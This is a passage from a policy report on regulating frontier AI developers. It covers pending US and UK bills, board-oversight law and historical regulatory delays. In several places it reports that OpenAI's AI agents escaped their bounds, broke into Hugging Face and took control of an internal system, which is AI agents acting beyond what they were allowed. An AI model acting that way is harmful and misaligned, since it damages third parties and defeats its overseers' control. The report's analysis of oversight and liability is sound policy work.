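It might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could have grounds to do so if a company publicly promised an audit and never arranged one. The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry had not led to any public enforcement action by early December.

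Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Other bills would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents or require them to maintain a way to shut their systems down.

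The FRONTIER Act's two sponsors had released a draft AI bill in early June, before they introduced the act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So although they introduced the act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, it wasn't a fast response.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Bills that have not passed by January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 votes to pass the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

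Britain has no frontier AI bill either. In July 2024 its government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI listed no such bill. Parliament's human rights committee called for one that same month. Britain still has no binding rule to control the danger from frontier models, even though its AISI was testing them before most countries had anyone who could.

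### Incapacity or choice

In the United States, much of the delay in binding rules on AI developers was deliberate, though slow rules are often taken as proof that governments can't keep up. California's legislature passed a strict bill within seven months of its introduction, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In 2026, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only cause, but ignorance of AI does not explain the outcome.

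The federal government has also tried to block state AI laws in general, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, but by December Congress had not written a law of its own. That month Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband funds from states with "onerous" rules.

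Inability to act explains more of the delay in Europe. The Commission could not have written good rules for frontier models in 2021, and it could not sensibly enforce the duties on high-risk systems before the standards existed. But legislators chose to give developers a year between the start of the duties on general-purpose models and the start of the power to fine. That choice was defensible if companies used the year to comply.

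The right response to a delay also depends on whether it was deliberate. More technical staff would help an authority that doesn't understand the models, but they would not have saved SB 1047 or Fiefia's bill.

### The case for restraint

Opponents of early rules think that AI will bring large gains and that poorly designed laws will postpone them. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that the CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, an assumption that no independent body has confirmed.

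CCIA's argument about consistency is better. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that operates in every state may face several definitions of the same product. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that such differences burden small firms most. That is a reason for care with AI laws in general, but it is a weaker argument against the frontier laws, because SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

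The other main argument is rivalry with China. If American developers slow down to satisfy regulators and Chinese ones don't, a rival government may end up controlling the most capable models, and the United States may be unable to regain its lead. On this view, a safety law that only American developers follow makes the world less safe. Trump has made American dominance in AI a central aim, and has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

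The argument is strongest against rules that stop or greatly delay development. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an escape within 15 days takes a large developer little time. European rules also apply to Chinese developers that sell models in Europe, and some of them received the first information requests. The administration's chip policy is hard to reconcile with its fear of losing the race. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped yet.

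The last argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Newsom made a version of it in 2024. Two years later, it is weaker when applied to runaway agents, because developers have described how their agents got out and what monitoring missed. It remains a good argument against writing technical details into a statute that legislators will find hard to amend.

### Developers who ask for rules

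Supporters of binding rules answer that voluntary promises fail when companies compete. A developer that pauses a dangerous test may fall behind one that continues, but a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. State officials have reached the same conclusion from the incidents. A bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to act immediately on large models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fiefia objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

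Some developers now support binding rules, at least in public. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed that law, but in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

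These companies may not want strict rules. OpenAI changed its position when it was under investigation and needed to look responsible. A company that helps write a rule can steer it towards things it already does, such as publishing a framework, and away from audits it might fail. Virkkunen suspects that even the warnings about dangerous AI may be partly marketing. She added that companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market.

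Self-interest doesn't make a proposal bad, however. The main frontier laws largely exempt small companies, which limits how much large developers could gain from burdens on smaller competitors. The more serious worry is that a weak national law would override stronger state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

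In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a version that would let states keep laws more protective than the bill. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed. A developer that wants strict rules everywhere has little reason to oppose her version, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would lose most of what it hoped to gain. Developers' lobbying on that clause will be better evidence of what they want than their general calls for regulation.

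## How boards were made to act on earlier risks

The new laws on AI developers require little of directors. Earlier scandals led to laws and lawsuits that put much more pressure on boards. The effects of those laws and lawsuits are a better guide to what changes directors' conduct than surveys of directors' concerns. The best-documented examples come from accounting fraud, cybersecurity and lawsuits over poor oversight.

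### Accounting fraud and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. Enron's board had waived the company's code of conduct to let him run them. On 25 June 2002, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. Congress was already working on reform bills because of Enron, and it moved faster after WorldCom's admission. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

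The act gave particular people particular duties:

- The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
- The audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, must hire and supervise the outside auditor.
- Management must report each year on the company's internal controls over its accounts. At larger companies, the auditor must check those controls too.
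- The company must disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, explain why.

In *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors*, Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that after the act, board committees met more often and directors were more likely to be financial experts. Directors' pay rose, and premiums doubled for the insurance that covers claims against directors and executives. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules on boards at about the same time, so the act probably caused only part of these changes.

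The expert provision let companies go without an expert if they explained why, but most preferred to have one. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, found that share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to audit committees. Prices did not react to appointees with broader financial experience, who can also count as experts under the rule. Expertise does not guarantee good oversight, however, since a retired accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee.

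The costs were higher than officials had expected. The SEC forecast that management's reports on internal controls would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. That comparison exaggerates the SEC's error, because its forecast left out auditors' fees and the companies surveyed were unusually large. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared small companies on either side of the size threshold for compliance. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously but lost market value.

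The SEC now wants to exempt more companies from the auditor's check. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the threshold for the full set of disclosure requirements from $700 million to $2 billion. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold, although many small companies are already exempt from the check.

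Sarbanes-Oxley covers AI agents only where they can affect the accounts. If a company lets an agent record payments, its internal controls have to cover what the agent does. The act doesn't require controls to stop an agent from breaking into someone else's server.

### From cyber guidance to a binding rule

The SEC took nearly 12 years to move from guidance on cybersecurity to a binding rule. Its staff issued the first guidance on 13 October 2011, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*. The Commission issued its own guidance in 2018. Both documents explained how existing disclosure duties applied to cyber risks and incidents, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes New Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*.

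The guidance had mixed results. Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, reports that some SEC commissioners thought the 2018 version largely repeated the 2011 one. Companies' disclosures improved afterward, but there was growing concern that they were inconsistent, hard to compare and of little help to investors making decisions. These are the impressions of lawyers and officials rather than measurements, and the SEC was using the same concern to justify a binding rule.

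Better disclosure would not prove better oversight. SolarWinds, a software company, listed its shares in October 2018, eight months after the second round of guidance. Its shareholders later alleged that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the following two years.

The SEC proposed a rule on cyber disclosure in 2022 and adopted it in July 2023. It requires listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, including how the board oversees it (SEC, 2023). Companies must also report a material cyber incident (one that would matter to a reasonable investor) within four business days.

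The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. Suppose a retailer discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March and takes three weeks to decide that it is material. The retailer then has until Friday 27 March to report the break-in, 25 days after discovering it. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in making the decision but sets no deadline for it.

The 2022 proposal would also have made companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise and, if so, name the director and describe the expertise, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SEC proposes new rules cybersecurity reporting*. The SEC dropped this requirement from the final rule, accepting the argument that managers do most of the work on cybersecurity and that directors with general experience of risk can often oversee them well. The accounting provision of 2002 therefore has no equivalent for cybersecurity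 or AI.

### Whether the 2023 rule changed conduct

A company that must describe its board's oversight of cyber risk each year has a reason to make sure that oversight exists. Niemann found a sharp rise in Fortune 100 companies disclosing cyber exercises, which is consistent with that effect but doesn't prove it. The increase began before the rule, and companies may have been running exercises for years before they disclosed them.

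Some of the rule's critics seem to believe that disclosure duties change how companies behave. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that, at a February event, SEC chairman Paul Atkins and a senior colleague criticised disclosure duties that in effect pressure companies into particular governance practices. That complaint makes sense only if companies change their practices to have something better to report.

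Banks have campaigned against the rule since at least 2025. In April 2026, the American Bankers Association and four other groups asked the SEC to stop requiring incident reports and annual descriptions of cyber risk management, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). They argued that cyber risk doesn't justify special treatment because companies already have to disclose any material risk. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) adds that the same groups wanted Congress to keep a law that lets companies share information about threats confidentially. Consumer groups wrote to the SEC about an earlier petition to end the incident reports.

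The banks' concern about timing is reasonable. A company may have to announce an attack before it has finished repairing its systems, and in 2023 a criminal gang tried to use the new rule to pressure a victim by reporting it to the SEC. The rule allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Confidential sharing can warn other companies without alerting criminals, but it gives shareholders no way to judge the board.

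Atkins is sympathetic to companies that want to disclose less. In July he said that years of added rules had produced paperwork that can "do more to obscure than to illuminate" (Atkins 2026, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*). The SEC is reviewing its disclosure requirements line by line, including those on cybersecurity oversight. It had aimed to propose changes to "rationalize disclosure practices" in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). By late November it had proposed changes to other disclosures, such as executive pay, but had not formally proposed repealing the incident rule.

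The SEC withdrew pending rules that would have required investment companies and advisers to adopt written cyber policies and report significant incidents (CyberScoop, *SEC withdrawals cyber rules for investment companies, advisers*). But in October it said it would examine financial firms' use of AI to make sure they were protected against cyberattacks (Corso 2026, *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*).

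### How shareholders can sue over poor oversight

The duty of oversight in Delaware dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health company whose staff had broken the law on payments to doctors. Lawyers still call these lawsuits Caremark claims. Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), the decision in the SolarWinds suit, sets out what shareholders have to show:

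1. **The board can't fairly decide whether to sue.** The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally controls it. Shareholders can take over only if at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves.
2. **The facts are specific.** Shareholders need details of what the directors knew and did, and they need them before any trial.
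3. **The directors acted in bad faith.** Most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.
4. **The directors failed in one of two ways.** Either they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the risk, or they had a system and consciously ignored what it told them. Lawyers call such warnings red flags.
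5. **The failure is connected to the harm.** A disaster during the directors' time in office is not enough.

Passing this test only gets the shareholders past a motion to dismiss. Most cases that get this far settle, so courts rarely decide whether the directors were liable.

### Why safety failures passed and a cyberattack did not

In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected customers with listeria, and three people died. The company made little except ice cream, yet its board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue over the board's lack of any system for overseeing food safety.

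A Delaware court did the same for Boeing's shareholders in 2021, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The shareholders had given enough evidence that the directors had failed to monitor compliance with aviation safety rules, even after the crashes.

The suit over the SolarWinds hack failed, though it too had looked promising. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' main product, which exposed up to 18,000 customers, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. One of the company's passwords had been "solarwinds123". The court agreed that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for companies of this kind, but it dismissed the suit in September 2022. The state's supreme court upheld the dismissal the following year.

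The shareholders' claim failed partly because the court could identify no law that SolarWinds had broken. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to binding safety rules, and their boards had not monitored compliance with them. SolarWinds had only official guidance on disclosure and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange, and neither covered how to protect its systems. How much to spend on cybersecurity was therefore a business judgment, which Delaware courts are reluctant to second-guess.

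SolarWinds was also the victim of a crime. In a 2021 case about a data breach at Marriott, another Delaware judge had written that the company "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". The SolarWinds court doubted that the board's conduct was connected closely enough to a criminal attack by outsiders for the directors to be liable.

Finally, the directors had exercised just enough oversight. They had assigned cybersecurity to committees, and at a briefing in February 2019 one committee learned that the company had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018. The court treated the briefing as an example of oversight, although the committees received no others in the two years before the attack.

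The court also found no sign that anyone had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. Under this test, directors who have a weak reporting system may be safer from liability than directors who receive many warnings and act on few. The duty gives boards a strong reason to set up a reporting system but little reason to check whether it works.

Boeing's case shows that a successful claim can change a board's membership without preventing another safety failure. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in safety or engineering. In January 2024, after the settlement, a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight.

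The SEC brought its own lawsuit against SolarWinds and the company's security chief. It dropped the case on 20 November 2025, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, an unsigned web page.

### The casino directors in Australia

Australian law has a lower bar for liability. Directors and executives must use reasonable care and diligence. The regulator, ASIC, can sue those who don't, and it doesn't have to show bad faith or wait for shareholders to act. The duty covers any serious risk to the company, so it can apply to cybersecurity and AI agents without a new statute.

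In December 2022, ASIC sued 11 directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over its handling of money laundering and other criminal activity (Mondaq, *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*). AICD's *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026) describes the case as the first against a board for how it oversaw non-financial risk. The finance chief and the chief casino officer admitted breaches before the trial.

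The Federal Court ruled on 5 March 2026, more than three years after ASIC sued. It held the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, liable but cleared all seven non-executive directors (ASIC 2026, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*). ASIC proved four of its seven claims against Bekier and all three against Martin (Hanrahan 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). In June the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

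The two executives had failed to give the board alarming information about junket operators, who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos, and about misleading dealings with a bank. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, says that the non-executive directors narrowly escaped liability and that the judge sharply criticised them for not scrutinising management enough. Directors may rely on managers until there are obvious warning signs. HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* says that courts judge directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

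Directors in Australia therefore also have some protection if they never hear of a problem, but executives who keep it from them can lose their careers. This gives a security chief or general counsel a personal reason to tell the board when an AI agent has entered other people's systems, and directors who have been told can no longer say they did not know.

The ruling also limits how directors can use AI to prepare for meetings. According to Ashurst, they must still engage with the board papers themselves, be open about any use of AI and follow a formal policy. In OnBoard's survey, many boards whose directors use AI had no such policy.

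### Comparing the levers

The table compares five ways to pressure a board. It separates attacks carried out with AI from agents that exceed their authority, because the law often treats victims and perpetrators differently.

| Lever | Best evidence of changed conduct | Attacks carried out with AI | A company's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | Boeing agreed to add a director with safety or engineering experience | Weak in Delaware if the victim broke no law; stronger in Australia | Stronger in Delaware if the company broke a binding rule or the board ignored earlier escapes |
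| Required expertise | More financial experts became directors after 2002 | No general US requirement for cyber or AI expertise | No general US requirement |
| Disclosure | More large companies report cyber exercises | Applies to listed companies | Applies to listed companies, but mainly when their own systems suffer |
| Insurance | Insurers ask about tested backups, but their effect is unclear | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy, including its cover for harm to others |
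| Investors | Share prices rose when accounting experts joined audit committees | Shareholders can vote, sell or sue | The same, but private developers have few shareholders |

The evidence is best for Sarbanes-Oxley because researchers could compare boards before and after a clear date. The law combined several measures, including expertise requirements and the threat of prison for executives, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its main advantage for boards trying to comply was its specific duties. An audit committee can check whether it has a financial expert or whether a control works far more easily than it can judge whether it has been diligent enough about AI.

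Directors almost never pay damages or legal costs with their own money. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only about a dozen cases in 25 years in which non-executive directors of US public companies had done so. The cases included Enron and WorldCom. Some directors will still take more care to avoid years of litigation and a damaged reputation.

Insurers could in principle make up for that by charging badly governed companies more. But Baker and Griffith (2010) found in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* that directors' insurers do very little to monitor how companies behave. Cyber insurers may be more demanding. They ask applicants whether they have tested their backups, not just whether they have any (Hinton 2026, *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*). None of the other levers in the table requires a company to have tested its readiness.

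Insurers have not yet got most companies to rehearse for AI incidents. Hinton reports that 64% of the more than 1,800 security professionals surveyed by ISACA, a professional association, said their organisations had never rehearsed for one, and 8% said they did so regularly. Many of those organisations may have no cyber insurance, and the survey doesn't compare insured companies with uninsured ones.

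In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish one of investors' tools, the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals in the documents a company sends out before its annual meeting. BCLP expects the SEC to approve this, possibly with changes, and then to face lawsuits (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). Without the rule, investors who want a vote on how a company controls its AI agents might have to rely on state law or pay to contact other shareholders themselves, though they could still vote against directors.

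### What reaches a developer's own agents

The SEC's incident rule is poorly suited to runaway agents. Its definition covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or information, so it may not cover an agent that damages only someone else's server. OpenAI's agents took control of one of its internal systems in July 2026, which might have met the definition. But OpenAI was not a listed company, and even a listed company would have had to report the event only if it was material.

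Without a general rule, disclosure has been slow and incomplete. The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosures fully explained the cause in only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold sells AI security, and its list can't include undisclosed incidents.

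Delaware's duty of oversight may fit these incidents better, because a developer whose agent breaks into another company is not the victim. Shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic, both Delaware companies, would still have to identify a binding rule that their company had broken, or persuade a court to extend the duty to ordinary business risks. California's SB 53 could supply such a rule if a developer failed to follow its own published safety framework.

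Shareholders would also need evidence that the directors had ignored a warning or had no reporting system. Such evidence would have been hard to find in July 2026, when OpenAI's incident leaders had not understood what the agents were doing. It should be easier to find after the next incident. Jarvis (2026), in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, reports an expectation that people will come to see incidents caused by AI agents as foreseeable. General news about other companies is not enough, since the SolarWinds court refused to treat industry-wide warnings as red flags. But directors who have read a report on their own company's escaped agents, and then approve more tests without asking what has changed, would have a much weaker defence than SolarWinds' directors.

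## How regulators caught up with earlier technologies, or did not

Historians' work and official records give usable dates for the regulatory response in five American cases: steamboat boilers, the drug thalidomide, recombinant DNA, the year 2000 computer fault and privately traded financial derivatives. In three cases, a rule that worked came within about five years of a prominent warning. The other two took 15 and 28 years. The cases mostly show how long binding rules took, and only the year 2000 fault also tested whether companies were ready.

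### Steamboat boilers

The first major boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, when engineers had only a rough idea of how their engines worked. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour, killing 13 people. Congress considered a bill that year but turned to other business and did not pass it, according to Mashaw (2008). Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws applied only to travel within one state and had little effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

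After another explosion in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find the cause. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that only 500 copies of the report appeared outside the institute's journal.

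The U.S. Senate passed a steamboat safety bill early in 1838. In April the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and the House then acted too. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July, and its duties took effect on 1 October. It required owners to have hulls inspected every year and boilers every six months, but it didn't define a safe boiler. Local judges appointed inspectors when an owner asked for one, and the owner paid each inspector five dollars. A captain could therefore look for a lenient inspector along his route, and inspectors had a reason to be lenient because it could bring them more fees.

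Under the act, a crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, but Mashaw reports only 18 federal prosecutions and nine convictions in the first decade. Six of the nine offenders had their penalties reduced or cancelled. The act's rule that captains open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped may itself have caused explosions. By 1842 insurers no longer covered steamboats against boiler explosions, so owners no longer faced pressure from insurers to prevent them.

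Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1852 just 33 days after a disaster on the Hudson River, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article. But a Senate committee had recommended many of the necessary technical rules in 1840, and Congress took 12 years to adopt them. In the last eight months of that delay, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry.

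The 1852 act specified the thickness of boiler iron and required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Local inspectors now received salaries, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw them. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could withdraw a licence without waiting for a jury. Eastern owners tended to oppose the change, but many western owners wanted a better inspection system.

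An official count put deaths at 1,571 in the five years before the 1852 act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers, which later reported nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors found. Langlois and colleagues made a better comparison by counting explosions per million passenger miles on the western rivers. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, the explosion rate was below what they projected from the earlier trend, by 77% in 1853 and 42% in 1860. The gap narrowed because better pumps and gauges were already making boilers safer, so the projected rate was also falling. Their study is an unpublished draft and assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but it suggests that the 1852 act sped up an improvement that had already begun.

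Even the stronger act had gaps. In 1865 the steamboat Sultana, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress put inspection under a central federal service in 1871.

### Thalidomide

Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it within 60 days. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and wrote a reform bill, but by 1962 Congress seemed ready to block it, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

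Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In November 1961, a German doctor warned that it caused severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it there. The FDA had never approved it, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. But the company that wanted to sell it in America was already distributing it for clinical trials. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says that more than 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug, compared with thousands worldwide.

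In July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive his drug bill. President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October, 11 months after the German warning about thalidomide. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

Requiring proof of effectiveness wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The disaster won votes for a bill that Kefauver had written largely for other reasons. His bill had also tried to control drug prices, but Congress dropped that part. The new rules on drug trials, including one on patients' consent, came closer to fixing what had gone wrong in America.

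### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a laboratory might put genes from a tumour virus into a common bacterium, and that the bacterium might then escape. In April 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg agreed to ask colleagues everywhere to postpone the most dangerous experiments, as Time's *Doomsday* describes. *Science* and *Nature* published the appeal that July.

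About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that they agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, had set up a committee in October 1974, and the committee met immediately after the conference. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the published appeal.

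The guidelines were conditions of NIH funding. A university laboratory that broke them could lose its grants, but a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of the new technique, had started up two months before the guidelines came out. Congress considered bills to cover every laboratory but passed none. On the day NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015)). The city later made the guidelines binding on every laboratory there.

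NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear. The guidelines may have prevented an accident, or the danger may always have been small. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the episode as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues in effect that self-policing by experts is never enough. The facts partly support both views, since scientists proposed the rules but a government funder made them binding.

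### The year 2000 computer fault

To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers had known this since the 1970s. The problem became widely known after the consultant Peter de Jager described it in *Computerworld*, a trade newspaper, in 1993.

Authorities mostly used powers they already had. American bank regulators warned banks about the year 2000 problem in 1996 and had examined their preparations by mid-1998. They set deadlines for banks to test their most important systems, and in October 1998 they issued enforceable standards. Other regulators concentrated on disclosure. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued an advisory on year 2000 reporting in April 1998, according to its *1998 General Press Releases* (1998).

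Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K effort was necessary. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) judges that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide was unproductive or misdirected. Barton reports in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC put the waste at $70 billion. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

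That is a good objection, but it doesn't prove that the spending was worthwhile. A fair test would compare similar companies that prepared to different degrees, and almost nobody ran one. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, complains 25 years later that serious evaluation is still missing. He cites an official American report that claimed success overall but concluded that small businesses could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Waiting makes sense for a shop whose invoices show the wrong date, but not for a bank whose error could spread to other banks overnight.

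### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on exchanges and arrange others, called over-the-counter derivatives, privately between two parties. On 7 May 1998 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked the public whether it should change its rules for over-the-counter derivatives. Its chair, Brooksley Born, said that "substantial changes" in the market required a review (CFTC, 1998).

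The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998) was a mild step. It promised that any new restriction would follow another round of comments and apply only to future contracts. Even so, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC said the same day that they had "grave concerns", partly because the review might cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. By 24 July, a House committee was considering a bill that would have stopped the CFTC from acting on over-the-counter derivatives even in an emergency. Born opposed the bill in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998).

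In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had made enormous bets with derivatives, nearly collapsed, and a group of banks rescued it. Congress still left most over-the-counter derivatives outside the CFTC's control when it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, calls the act's changes to futures law the most significant in 25 years.

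The face value of the derivatives market grew from about $72 trillion in mid-1998 to more than $670 trillion ten years later, though face value greatly overstates the money at risk. In 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on derivatives tied to mortgages, and the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. In July 2010 Congress passed a reform that required traders to put many derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and demand security from both. The first of these requirements took effect in March 2013.

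One regulator asked the right question ten years before the crisis, and other regulators helped to stop that inquiry, so ignorance does not explain this gap. But we can't be sure that rules from 1998 would have prevented the damage, because the kind of contract that ruined AIG was still rare then and reckless mortgage lending would have caused large losses anyway.

### The intervals compared

In the table, a rule "worked" if it dealt with the main danger and an authority could enforce it against most of the organisations it covered. That is partly a matter of judgement.

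| Case | Early warning | First new rule | Rule that worked | Time from warning to working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1824, bill in Congress | July 1838 | August 1852 | 28 years |
| Drug approval | 1959, Senate hearings | October 1962 | October 1962 | 3 years |
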